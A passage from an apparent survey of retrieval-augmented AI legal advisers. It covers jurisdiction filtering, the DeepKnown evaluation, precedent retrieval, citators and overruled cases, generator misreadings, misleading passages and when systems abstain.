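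Hard filters suit cases where the user's location is certain. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) describes a caseworker in New York who asks about Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Filtering by tags for New York and Medicaid keeps Ohio's law out of the results every time. The paper says this kind of filtering supports "provable guarantees" about relevance, but these hold only if the tags are correct.

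The timing of the filter also matters. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* describes a system that retrieves more candidates than it needs, then discards those from other jurisdictions. Like a reranker, this filter can't recover a document that the first search missed. Filtering before ranking avoids this problem. The system sensibly turns the filter off for questions that compare countries, since these need documents from more than one jurisdiction.

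The regulated subject is harder to filter than the place, because whether the user belongs to the regulated group is often the legal question itself. If a bakery with two tables asks about Aldmere's fee, someone has to read the definition of "catering premises" to know whether the notice applies. A filter that relies on a label decides this before the generator has seen the definition. *The 3rd Place Solution of CCIR CUP 2025* (2025), a competition entry, uses a more flexible method, in which a language model reads each provision with the name of its code and rules out those it judges could not possibly be a key basis for the answer. This can take account of the wording, but it needs extra model calls, and the model may rule out the wrong provision.

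### A deployed system in China

The most detailed account of hard filters in use comes from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*. Their system, DeepKnown, serves staff at Chinese public-service counters and hotlines, who may need to know whether a firm qualifies for a subsidy or which office is responsible. It works as follows:

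1. When a document arrives, software extracts its issuer, number, dates and type, its links to other versions, and the places and subjects it covers. People review the results.
2. The system divides the document by its own articles, and each passage inherits the document's labels.
3. When a question arrives, the system excludes documents whose labels don't fit before it ranks the rest. It does this only if its confidence in a label exceeds a threshold. Below that, the label only adjusts the ranking.
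4. If too little evidence remains, the system relaxes the filters one at a time in a fixed order.
5. The generator starts only if the remaining evidence satisfies the question's requirements for place, subject and date. Otherwise the system withholds the answer and states what information is missing.

The threshold in step 3 is a sensible response to the mislabelled notice because it stops uncertain labels from removing the right document, though a wrong label assigned with high confidence can still remove it.

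Wang and colleagues don't give the order in which step 4 relaxes the filters, though it could matter a lot. In the café example, relaxing the subject filter might bring in a general rule on the use of pavements, while relaxing the place filter would bring back Brackwell's fee. The check in step 5 should stop the system from using that fee, but the paper doesn't explain how the check treats documents retrieved after a filter is relaxed.

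The researchers compared DeepKnown with Google's Gemini File Search, a hosted service that answers questions about documents an operator uploads. File Search ran with Gemini 3.5 Flash and the gemini-embedding-2 model. Both systems received about 73,000 documents and the same 200 questions. For partial-answer questions, the documents support only part of the answer, so a good response has to say which part is missing. GPT-5.5 scored each response by the share of expected points it covered, and the table shows the average scores out of 100.

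| Type of question | Number | DeepKnown | Gemini File Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (one provision) | 106 | 99.0 | 91.1 |
| Complex (several conditions or documents) | 81 | 96.8 | 86.6 |
| Partial answer | 13 | 92.3 | 73.1 |
| All | 200 | 97.7 | 88.1 |

Overall, DeepKnown scored 9.6 points higher than the hosted service, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7 to 13.8. DeepKnown received full marks on 189 questions and never scored zero, while the hosted service received full marks on 166 and zero on 15. One of those 15 was about the allowance that Shenzhen's Longhua District pays certain new doctoral graduates, and the hosted service gave 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000.

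### How much of the gap comes from the filters

Wang and colleagues work for the company that sells DeepKnown and produced the test. AI helped to write the questions and expected answers. The "business owner" set the standard for an acceptable answer and reviewed the questions and answers, and people then made spot checks. This leaves room for error. When Shah and colleagues checked an AI-built answer key for their 60 solar cases, they had to drop 18 because the key had the wrong outcome. The company did publish the questions, answers and scores, and it chose the 200 questions by a random procedure that didn't use either system's results. The judge wasn't told which system had written an answer, but DeepKnown's answers begin with a fixed notice to consult the cited text, which could have identified them if the judge's copy included it.

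The larger problem is that the two systems differ in almost everything, including their retrievers, generators, indexes and answer templates, and any of these could have contributed to the 9.6-point difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an operator choosing between products faces exactly this comparison. Their argument is fair for choosing a product, but the comparison doesn't show that hard filters caused the difference.

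Some of the difference clearly has another cause. The hosted service returned nothing for six questions and gave no citation for two more, and all eight scored zero under the rules. Full marks on those eight would have raised its average by 4 points, so they account for up to 4 of the 9.6 points. The other seven zeros were wrong answers with citations. One gave county figures for a question about city-wide housing targets, which looks like a mistake a place filter might prevent. The others may have come from the wrong document or from misreading the right one, and the researchers didn't have the retrieval records needed to tell which.

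The hosted service also ran without the filters it offers. Operators of Google's *File Search* can label files and restrict a search to those with matching labels, according to its documentation. *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal* (Solovyev and Dwivedi, 2026) promoted the feature in May. An operator could label each notice with its city and filter by city, but would still have to work out separately which notices have replaced others. The feature may not always work. In a forum post, *metadataFilter on File Search tool returns zero grounding/empty responses*, a developer reports that a filter returned nothing even though the store contained matching documents. This is a single report, and some documents were missing from the unfiltered results too.

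The rule for withholding answers remains largely untested because all 200 questions had a source document. The researchers drew them from a published set of 460 and excluded the 40 that the documents couldn't answer. The 13 partial-answer questions come closest to testing the rule. DeepKnown received full marks on 11 of them and the hosted service on 6, a promising result from a very small sample. Running the 40 excluded questions would show whether DeepKnown withholds answers when it should. Rerunning the original 200 with its filters off would show how much the filters contribute, and adding place labels to the hosted service would show how much of the gap an operator could close without buying a specialised system.

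## Finding and reading precedent cases

A court states a rule while settling a particular dispute, rather than in general terms as a statute does. An AI adviser can therefore retrieve a real decision from the right court and still take the wrong rule from it.

### What using a precedent requires

In 1932 the House of Lords decided *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a Scottish case. May Donoghue said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to rely on, and she sued the manufacturer instead.

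Suppose a man in Glasgow cuts his mouth on glass in a jar of jam that his sister gave him, and asks whether he can claim against the company that made it. Consumer protection laws might also help him today, but a lawyer who wanted to rely on *Donoghue* would take these steps:

1. Find a case that is alike in the respects that matter. The snail and the ginger beer don't matter. It does matter that the product reached the consumer sealed, so nobody was likely to inspect it after it left the factory.
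2. Extract the holding, which is that a manufacturer in this position owes the consumer a duty to take reasonable care.
3. Check the court's rank and what later courts have done with the case. The House of Lords was the highest court for Scottish civil appeals, so lower courts must follow the decision unless a higher authority has since changed the rule.
4. Decide whether the other side can distinguish the case, which means showing that it doesn't apply because the facts differ in an important way. If the shop had opened the jars to add labels under the lids, the company could argue that the glass got in there.

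Similarity search helps mainly with the first step. Even there, it measures how similar the wording is, which may have little to do with whether the cases are alike in the ways that matter.

### Searching for similar cases

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests on Canadian case law. A user writes that an ex keeps coming back into the house, even after the police got involved, and asks whether there is a real penalty. Searches with the embedding models Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Kanon 2 returned a murder case in which the police had entered the accused's home, an equipment trailer, without permission. Both situations involve the police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but in the murder case it was the police who entered. Gemini Embedding 2 returned a case about years of violence against a partner, but the retrieved passage didn't discuss entry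 into a home.

A small change in the facts can also make different cases relevant. The researchers' instructions for writing questions include an example about a parent whose eight-year-old son threw one punch and seriously injured someone. In a variation, the son is 17. The two questions differ by a single number, so their embeddings are probably very close, but Canadian law doesn't allow a criminal conviction for something a child did before turning 12. A search using the question about the eight-year-old could easily return sentencing decisions about teenagers.

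To measure how often a search finds the right cases, researchers need a list of which cases are relevant to each question. Paying lawyers to make that list is expensive, so many tests use citations instead. If one decision cites another, the cited case counts as a correct result. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, criticise a dataset that takes the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases and treats whatever the lawyers cited as the relevant law. They point out that courts around the world still cite *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, for points of law unrelated to those facts. A judgment about a surveyor's careless report might cite it for the general idea of a duty of care. Under such a test, a search based on the facts of the surveyor's case would have to return *Donoghue*, and would lose marks for returning a very similar dispute that the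 lawyers hadn't cited.

This objection is strongest when the search query is a statement of facts. In some other tests, the query is the paragraph around the citation, which usually states the legal point, so the label is more informative. But retrieving a relevant case still counts as an error if the court didn't cite it.

Zhao and colleagues avoided citation labels by paying people to do the research. They built their benchmark as follows:

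1. They sampled a Canadian decision and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a question that the decision could answer, in the style of an invented user.
2. The model wrote eight variations of each question. Four kept the facts and changed the focus or the person asking, and four changed a small fact. Half imitated members of the public and half imitated legal professionals.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed about 20% of the questions, for example because they contradicted themselves or gave away the source.
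4. Law students and a paralegal looked for relevant cases with ordinary legal research tools and selected passages from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer from those passages, which they then checked and edited.

The result is 532 questions with an average of six relevant documents each. The corpus has 1,117 documents from 1940 to 2026, averaging 7,550 words. Nearly all are court and tribunal decisions. No questions concern Quebec, which follows civil law. The corpus is far smaller than a commercial database, which would contain many more misleadingly similar cases.

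Even so, the best of 46 set-ups found only 46% of the labelled documents in its first ten results, compared with 19% for the best keyword search. The best set-up used Gemini Embedding 2 and had a language model draft an answer after each search, then added the draft to the next query. The draft probably helps, as naming the legal issue before searching does, because it uses more of the courts' vocabulary than the user's question.

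The 46% figure depends on incomplete labels. Legal experts reviewed the results of four strong set-ups on 30 questions and found that many of the documents counted as errors were relevant. Adding those documents to the list of correct results still lowered recall for most of the set-ups, because each then had more documents to find.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a lawyer doesn't need every relevant case, because a few may be enough to support a sound answer. This is a good reason to worry less about low recall for cases than for statutes, where one missing exception can reverse the answer. Low recall is still a risk with cases, though, because the system could miss one that overruled those it retrieved.

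A similarity search also returns its nearest matches when no relevant case exists, unless the designer sets a minimum score. This probably explains why Lexis+ AI told Magesh and colleagues in 2024 that the fictional Judge Luther Wilgarten had written the opinion in *Luther v. Locke*. The researchers think the search matched the plaintiff's surname and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short decision. The answer also described an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis, which should have raised doubts about who wrote the opinion. The author was a Judge Brinkema. A simple check of the judge's name against the court record would have caught the mistake.

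### Misreading the decision

The following errors also come from the tests that Magesh and colleagues ran on Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024 and on Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. The examples therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in current products.

One kind of error reverses the holding. *Robers v. United States* (2014) concerned how much a man convicted of mortgage fraud had to repay the banks. The law reduces the amount by any part of the lost property that the victim has got back. According to Westlaw's tool, the Supreme Court had established that a lender gets back part of the loan money when it receives the collateral, in this case the house that secured the loan. The Court actually held that receiving the collateral does not count, because the property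 the banks lost was the money.

In two similar errors, Westlaw's tool reported a view that the court had rejected on appeal. The Supreme Court of Alaska had reversed a trial court's refusal to allow damages for emotional harm after a misdiagnosis, but the tool presented the refusal as the Supreme Court's view. It also reported that a California court had found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable, when that court had reversed this finding. An appeal court has to describe the ruling it is reviewing, so a passage from that description can easily look like the court's conclusion.

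A tool can also attribute a party's statement to the court. *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007) concerned the online virtual world Second Life. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that the court had recognised participants' full intellectual property protection for the digital content they created or owned. In the cited passage, the court was only reporting that Linden, the defendant, had announced that it would recognise such protection, so a user could have mistaken a company's promise for a legal right.

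The same tool reported that a federal appeals court had recognised a section of the US Code as unconstitutional in *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*. The defendant had made that argument, and the court had rejected it.

Sometimes the answer leaves out what the court decided about the law. An answer from Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* (2023) for a new Missouri provision that made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. In that decision, the Missouri Supreme Court struck down the legislation that contained the provision. The answer drew on the court's account of the facts and its analysis but omitted the outcome. A homeless person who relied on it would have believed that an invalid law still applied.

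Errors about court rank can be harder to notice because the answer may look careful and balanced. An answer from Lexis+ AI described the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, as not having settled what an employee must prove about causation in a retaliation claim under the Family and Medical Leave Act. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* for one standard and two trial court decisions for another. But the question was settled, because *Lapham* was the most recent controlling decision and the other two were older rulings from lower courts. In another example, Westlaw's tool attributed a conclusion by a smaller panel of Ninth Circuit judges to the full court, which had overruled it.

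Better search would not fix all of these errors. Magesh and colleagues identified reasoning errors, such as the one about *Bragg*, in 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool, 49% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. Labelling passages as facts, arguments or rulings, as Sha and colleagues do, could plausibly remedy confusion about who is speaking, but it wouldn't help with *Lapham*, where the tool needed information about how the courts rank.

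CanLegalRAGBench provides newer evidence about these errors. An automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 20% to 29% of the claims in the answers as unsupported, depending on the model and set-up. The researchers then examined 25 flagged claims from each of two set-ups. In one, Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, received passages only from the documents the annotators had chosen, so it couldn't be misled by an irrelevant case. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash received ordinary search results. The table converts the researchers' percentages into counts. The Gemma column adds up to 26 because one claim had two errors.

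| Type of error | Example | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misapplied law | Using the test for litigation privilege to decide a question of solicitor-client privilege | 3 | 3 |
| Non-binding text treated as law | Presenting the minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* as the majority's | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong source cited | Citing a document that never mentions social media for a point about tweets | 2 | 2 |
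| Rule made weaker or stronger | Replacing "must do so if requested" with "must do so" | 2 | 1 |
| Roles confused | Giving an applicant a duty that belongs to a government commission | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence wrongly called missing | Finding who has the burden of proof, then concluding that the evidence doesn't settle it | 2 | 0 |
| Outside knowledge added | Extending the retrieved rule with a general assumption about legal powers | 0 | 2 |
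| Wrong jurisdiction | Crediting a British Columbia decision to the Yukon courts | 0 | 1 |
| Fact about the user assumed | Treating sick leave for burnout as proof of a mental disability | 0 | 1 |
| Section number misread | Taking the number in a page header for the number of the rule | 1 | 0 |
| False alarm by the judge | Flagging an introductory sentence as unsupported | 11 | 15 |

The samples are too small to compare the two models, and about half of the flagged claims were false alarms. But the Vavilov error is a useful warning, because the model made it even though the search covered only the right documents. The Yukon error is more serious than a wrong place name, because the answer seems to have changed the case's location to match the user's, which makes a merely persuasive decision look like one from the user's own courts.

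Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation largely leaves out the age of a case and the authority of its court. A system could therefore score well on this benchmark while relying on cases that are no longer good law.

### Overruled cases behind valid citations

When a court overrules a case, it has to explain the rule it is rejecting. The decision may then closely match a question about the old rule, and a tool that reads only the explanation will mistake the old rule for current law.

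This seems to have happened when Lexis+ AI answered a question about car searches in California. Its answer was that if a driver can't produce identification, the police may search the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. The answer attributed this rule to a case called *Arturo D.* and linked to *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A driver who asked whether such a search was lawful would have received the wrong answer.

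Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions by applying the abandoned "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which only describes that standard, and Lexis displayed *Reynolds* with a positive symbol from Shepard's, its service for checking whether cases are still good law. The researchers ran this question before designing the main test, so it isn't part of their results.

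Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake about the undue burden standard, although all three articles it cited discussed the reversal of *Casey*. One had "Overturning of *Roe v. Wade*" in its title.

An adviser that checks only the cases it links to would miss both of Lexis+ AI's errors. Checking every case named in the answer would at least have caught *Arturo D.* For the other answers, the adviser would have to check the legal standard itself, which is harder because a standard has no citation number to look up.

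### What citators add and what they miss

According to the Purdue Global library, a citator is a service that records both a case's own history, such as whether a higher court reversed it on appeal, and how courts have treated it in later cases. The main US citators are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Legal editors read the decisions and assign labels, which the services show as coloured flags.

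This gives an AI adviser information that the text of an old judgment can't contain, since *Arturo D.* reads the same today as it did before *Lopez*. But a flag on a whole case can be too coarse. According to Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags*, a red flag means that a case is no longer good law for at least one of its points. Suppose a court decides how much notice a landlord must give and when a landlord may keep a deposit, and a higher court later rejects only the part about notice. An adviser that discards every red-flagged case will lose a valid precedent on deposits, while one that ignores the flag may give a tenant the wrong notice period.

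Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Edge* describes a red-striped flag that KeyCite now uses for cases overruled in part. A retrieval system needs to attach this information to the affected passages to use it well, because the generator may receive only a few paragraphs of the case.

Implied overruling is harder to detect. In Thomson Reuters' example, Case C relies on a rule from Case A, and Case B later overrules Case A without mentioning Case C. No later decision directly criticises Case C, but the rule it relies on has been overruled. Thomson Reuters says in *Know that you are citing good law with KeyCite Overruling Risk* that traditional citators don't warn users about such cases. KeyCite warns of this risk with an orange icon, which also appears beside the paragraphs most at risk, according to the company's *KeyCite Overruling Risk*.

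Gallagher Law Library's *Overruling Risk* (2018) gives an example from Washington State. In *Weiss v. Lonnquist* (2013), an appeals court said that a dismissed lawyer couldn't sue for wrongful discharge because she had another effective option, complaining to the bar association about her boss. Westlaw marks the case with the orange icon because a later decision overruled a case that *Weiss* relies on. Someone still has to read further to work out whether the overruled point was essential to the decision in *Weiss*.

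Citators also make mistakes. *Is it a “Good” Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) reviews Paul Hellyer's 2018 comparison of the three US services. Hellyer looked at 357 pairs of cases in which at least one service had labelled the later court's treatment of the earlier case as negative. All three agreed on the negative label in only 53 pairs, or 15%, according to beSpacific's post about the review, *Is it a “Good” Case?*. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different editorial standards, because a mild criticism doesn't always deserve a warning. But Hellyer also found that one wrong label could lead to further errors in the records of other cases. The services may have improved since 2018.

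A missing flag can do more harm if a language model reads it as proof that a case is sound. Shah and colleagues found that models checking technical standards trusted an incomplete record in this way, and the result held for both random sets of removed entries. An adviser should therefore take a missing flag to mean only that no problem has been recorded.

It also matters when a system applies the flags. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. In one answer about when a court may decide related legal issues, it added an exception with no citation. The wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, in a Missouri decision that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its text first and then suppressed citations to red-flagged cases. If so, it removed the citation that would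 have revealed the problem but left the bad rule in the answer. It would be safer to give the generator each case's status before it writes, and to show the user any flagged case the answer relies on.

### Using a model to read later decisions

An operator without a commercial citator could have a language model read later decisions and record how they treat earlier ones. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested a simple version of this task on 236 US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier cases. The decisions had a median length of 17,607 words. Each model received the full text of a decision and had to name every case it had overruled. In separate tasks, the researchers asked the models whether a newer case had overruled an older one, and whether the older case had overruled the newer one, which is impossible.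 The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Named all, 1810–1881 (17 decisions) | Named all, 1882–1953 (65) | Named all, 1954–2025 (154) | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 72% | 75% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 54% | 82% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 25% | 39% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 97% |
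| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0% | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models handle older cases less well, and attribute this to training on mostly modern texts. The pattern is clear for GPT-5 but much weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score barely changes between the two later periods. The earliest period also has only 17 decisions, so each one counts for almost 6 points. Qwen3-235B's scores near zero are surprisingly low for a model of its size, so a technical problem seems possible.

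Some answers marked wrong were partly right. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, and a model that named only one of them got no credit. Other answers were plainly wrong, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was asked about *Garland v. Washington* (1914) and named *Miles v. Graham*, which the Court didn't decide until 1925.

The form of the question also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled cases correctly for 173 decisions but confirmed the overruling for only 100, usually because it answered "unknown". GPT-5 rarely answered "unknown", but it wrongly denied 55 of the overrulings. A wrong denial is the more dangerous error, because an adviser that makes it tells the user that an overruled case is still good law. The high scores in the last column are less reassuring than they look, since a model that answered "false" to everything would score 100% there.

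These were 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. But the task was easier than a citator's work in one important respect, because every decision explicitly overruled an earlier one.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested a wider range of treatments. They had four models classify how the later court treated the earlier case in 239 pairs from Hellyer's study, using five groups: neutral citation, noted conflict, limited or distinguished, criticized, and invalidated. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 79.1% correct. But 156 of the pairs were in the limited or distinguished group, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65%. Gemini found 21 of the 30 invalidated cases, which isn't good enough for an adviser to rely on it alone.

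The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the models read the whole later decision or only the paragraphs about the earlier case. This could affect the results, since in some decisions the deciding information was in a footnote.

Some of the errors were matters of opinion. One court refused to follow the rule in *In re Matthews*, saying the rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". The model labelled this as criticism, while the expert label was "not followed", and Demir and Canbaz consider both labels defensible. The error about *Kail v. Heckler* was more serious. The model said the later court had narrowed *Kail*, but the court left *Kail* unchanged and was correcting a claimant who had read it too broadly. As in the answer about *Bragg*, the model had confused the court's position with a party's.

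Distinguished cases cause a further difficulty because they remain good law, so a check for overruling won't exclude them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers took paragraphs that correctly cited a case and replaced that case with another authority it had distinguished or criticised. The results suggest that these substitutions are hard to catch. An AI adviser could make the same substitution by accident, because a passage that distinguishes an earlier case contains the names of both cases and much of the same legal vocabulary.

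## Writing an answer from the retrieved text

After the search, the generator, a language model, receives the question, a handful of passages and usually an instruction to answer from them. Both the passages and what the model learned in training affect which word it predicts next. The answer can follow either one or mix the two, and the reader can't tell which from the text alone.

### Memory and retrieved text

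Mixing the retrieved text with what the model learned in training causes trouble when the model has learned one rule much better than another. Suppose a 17-year-old in Germany runs an online shop with all the necessary approvals and asks whether a supply contract binds her. Most writing on minors' contracts is presumably about the general rule that a minor needs a parent's consent, but her case falls under § 112 of the Civil Code, the special rule for minors who run a business. The model may follow the better-known rule even if the search found the right section. Magesh and colleagues warn of this problem but did not measure it.

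Magesh and colleagues' concern remains open because the evidence against it comes from simpler conflicts. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models up-to-date documents, the models followed them at least 97% of the time. A special rule, however, is valid law alongside the general one and doesn't contradict it, so the model has to work out which one covers the facts. It could describe § 112 accurately and still apply the general rule.

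Memory also makes correct answers harder to interpret. Demir gave models only a case's citation and asked them to pick its holding from five options. The strongest models were right about three times in four, while random guessing would be right one time in five. A correct statement of a well-known holding is therefore weak evidence that the model used the passage it cites.

### Conditions lost in the writing

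An answer can also go wrong when the retrieved source is relevant and correct. Two answers that Magesh and colleagues collected from Ask Practical Law AI in spring 2024 left out or reversed a condition:

| Subject | The rule or cited article | The tool's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suing the US government over intentional wrongs by federal officers | The officer need not have been searching, seizing or arresting at the time | The government is liable only if the officer was doing one of these |
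| Guns and domestic violence restraining orders in the Fifth Circuit | Federal law bars possession, but the Fifth Circuit had held that law unconstitutional | Such a person can be prohibited from buying a gun |

The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's gun ruling in June 2024, after the test. In both examples, the cited article put the missing point in a sentence beginning with "However". The system may have passed the generator only the text before that sentence, or the generator may have received the sentence and left it out.

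The same tool's answer about dying people's statements described the rule as "commonly invoked" in homicide cases but omitted that it applies only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. This replaced a legal limit with a remark about how often lawyers use the rule. A reader could easily miss the error because the answer still mentions homicide and cites the correct rule of evidence.

### Passages that distract

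Most searches also return some text that doesn't help. Wang and colleagues, who built the DeepKnown system for Chinese public services, report that earlier research, including a 2024 study by Cuconasu and others, found that irrelevant passages with high search scores harmed answers more than random passages did. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how models cope with distracting documents, notes that Cuconasu's team even found some off-topic documents helpful. The models in the 2024 study are now old, but the likely explanation still applies. A passage that ranks highly without answering the question shares the question's subject and vocabulary, so it contains material that could be mistaken for an answer.

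Lexis+ AI made this kind of mistake when Magesh and colleagues asked about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court deciding on a fairness-based remedy also settle related legal issues. The tool instead described the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a court turns away people who have acted in bad faith. The case it cited discusses only clean hands.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, measured how often passages like these override something a model already knows. Their 959 multiple-choice questions include 400 about minimum wages in US states. One might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The researchers prepared three passages for each question:

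- a correct passage, with the rate for that date;
- a true passage with the wrong scope, such as California's rate a year later;
- a false passage, which gives the later rate as the one for 2015.

The last two support the same wrong option, and another option lets the model answer that the information is insufficient. The researchers tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly both from memory and with the correct passage.

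| Passages supplied | Correct answers | Answers that followed the misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, wrong scope | 57% | 29% |
| False | 18% | 75% |
| True, wrong scope, plus the correct passage | 99% | 1% |
| False, plus the correct passage | 77% | 21% |

OLMo 2 13B raises the 29% average considerably. It followed the wrong-scope passage 73% of the time, while the other five models did so 16% to 26% of the time. The third row is encouraging for legal advice because it suggests that a neighbouring state's rule does little harm as long as the right rule is also present and both passages name their state.

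False passages were harder to overcome, and their position made a large difference. Models followed the false passage 38% of the time when it came first and 4% of the time when the correct passage came first. The first passage was also the closest to the question in this test, so its advantage may have come from being close rather than from being first. In law, the closest equivalent to a false passage is probably an old guide that presents a repealed rule as current. Systems often supply passages in rank order, so the ranking could affect the answer even when the correct passage is included.

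When asked directly whether a passage with the wrong scope applied to the question, the models correctly said no only 62% of the time. In 20% of the cases where they said no, they had still followed the passage when answering the question. Every passage stated its date, place or subject explicitly, which many legal passages don't, so real mismatches may be harder to spot. On the other hand, the test left out the largest models and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode.

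Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, suggest that relevant passages cause more errors than irrelevant ones. Their software split answers about EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code into single factual claims. When GPT-5 answered the data protection questions using keyword search, 47.5% of its claims counted as incorrect but had support in a relevant passage, compared with 1.4% that counted as incorrect but had support in an irrelevant one. Das and colleagues conclude that generators tend to misread or over-generalise relevant text. The figures don't really show this, because a claim counted as incorrect if the reference answer didn't support it. A true detail from the regulation would count as incorrect if the reference answer left it out, and GPT-5 may have written fuller answers than the reference.

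### When the sources do not settle the question

When none of the passages contains the answer, the system should abstain, which means declining to answer or explaining what is missing. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this with general-knowledge questions in *Sufficient Context*. They call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

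Retrieval made the models of 2024 less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Gemini must have known some of the answers, so its 100% abstention rate was probably partly due to the instructions. Abstention should also fall when retrieval finds the answer. But when the retrieved text was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any retrieved text may make a model more confident. This seems plausible, since even an irrelevant statute contains section numbers, deadlines and legal phrases that a model can use to write a convincing answer.

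Demir tested current models on a legal version of this problem. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion that cites another case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model had to choose the missing holding from five options or answer that none of them fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a holding in 38% of these questions, GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. These are mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, so larger ones may well do better. Demir attributes the habit partly to how developers train and grade models, because a model can earn a point by guessing but not by admitting ignorance.

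A search may find a statute but miss a definition it depends on. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from South Korean fire-safety rules, which treat a floor as windowless if its qualifying openings add up to no more than one-thirtieth of its floor area. Windowless floors need extra equipment, such as sprinklers. A separate building decree defines floor area, measuring it from the centrelines of the walls. If the search returns only the fire-safety rule, the system has no source for how to measure the floor and could easily assume an everyday meaning.

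The researchers wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions of this kind, each of which needs two linked provisions, and then withheld one of the two. They report that models adapted to the field were more likely to hallucinate when a provision was missing. This suggests a risk for operators who plan to train a model on their own area of law. But "cannot be answered" was the only correct choice in these cases, so a specialised model that remembered the right definition and answered from it would also have lost marks. Some of the apparent hallucinations may therefore be accurate recall of text the model was not given.

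Facts about the user can be missing too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about people who represent themselves in court, cites a 2025 experiment in which models silently assumed values for omitted details 41.1% of the time. It also cites a finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

### Getting a system to abstain

The easiest remedy is an instruction to the model. Wang, Chu and colleagues told their models to use only passages that apply to the question, and to abstain if none applied or if the applicable ones conflicted. When the models received only a true passage with the wrong scope, wrong answers that followed it fell from 29% to 15%. Abstentions rose from 12% to 78%, and correct answers from memory fell from 57% to 7%. For legal advice, this is probably a good tradeoff, because an answer from memory would have no source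 for the user to check. A greater drawback is that the models also became more hesitant when they had the correct passage, and their accuracy fell from 99% to 91%.

The instruction was less effective against conflicting passages. When a correct and a false passage appeared together, the models abstained only 44% of the time, although they were told to. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites Setiawan's similar finding that telling small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

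A system can test the evidence separately instead of relying on the generator's own judgment. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro read a question and its passages and decide whether the passages were sufficient. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. Models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages failed this test, so the researchers did not want a system to abstain every time. They combined a sufficiency label from a cheaper model with the generator's stated confidence, and the system abstained when the two together suggested a high risk of error. Among the questions the system did answer, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%.

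Many of the correct answers they wanted to keep came from memory or from a lucky guess at a yes/no question. Such answers are less worth keeping in a legal adviser, so the stricter rule may suit it better.

A passage can also be sufficient in this sense without being true or in force. The repealed version of § 574b, which required a tenant's objection to be in writing, gives a definite answer about an emailed objection. The test is therefore useful only after the system has removed law from the wrong date or place, and DeepKnown follows that order.

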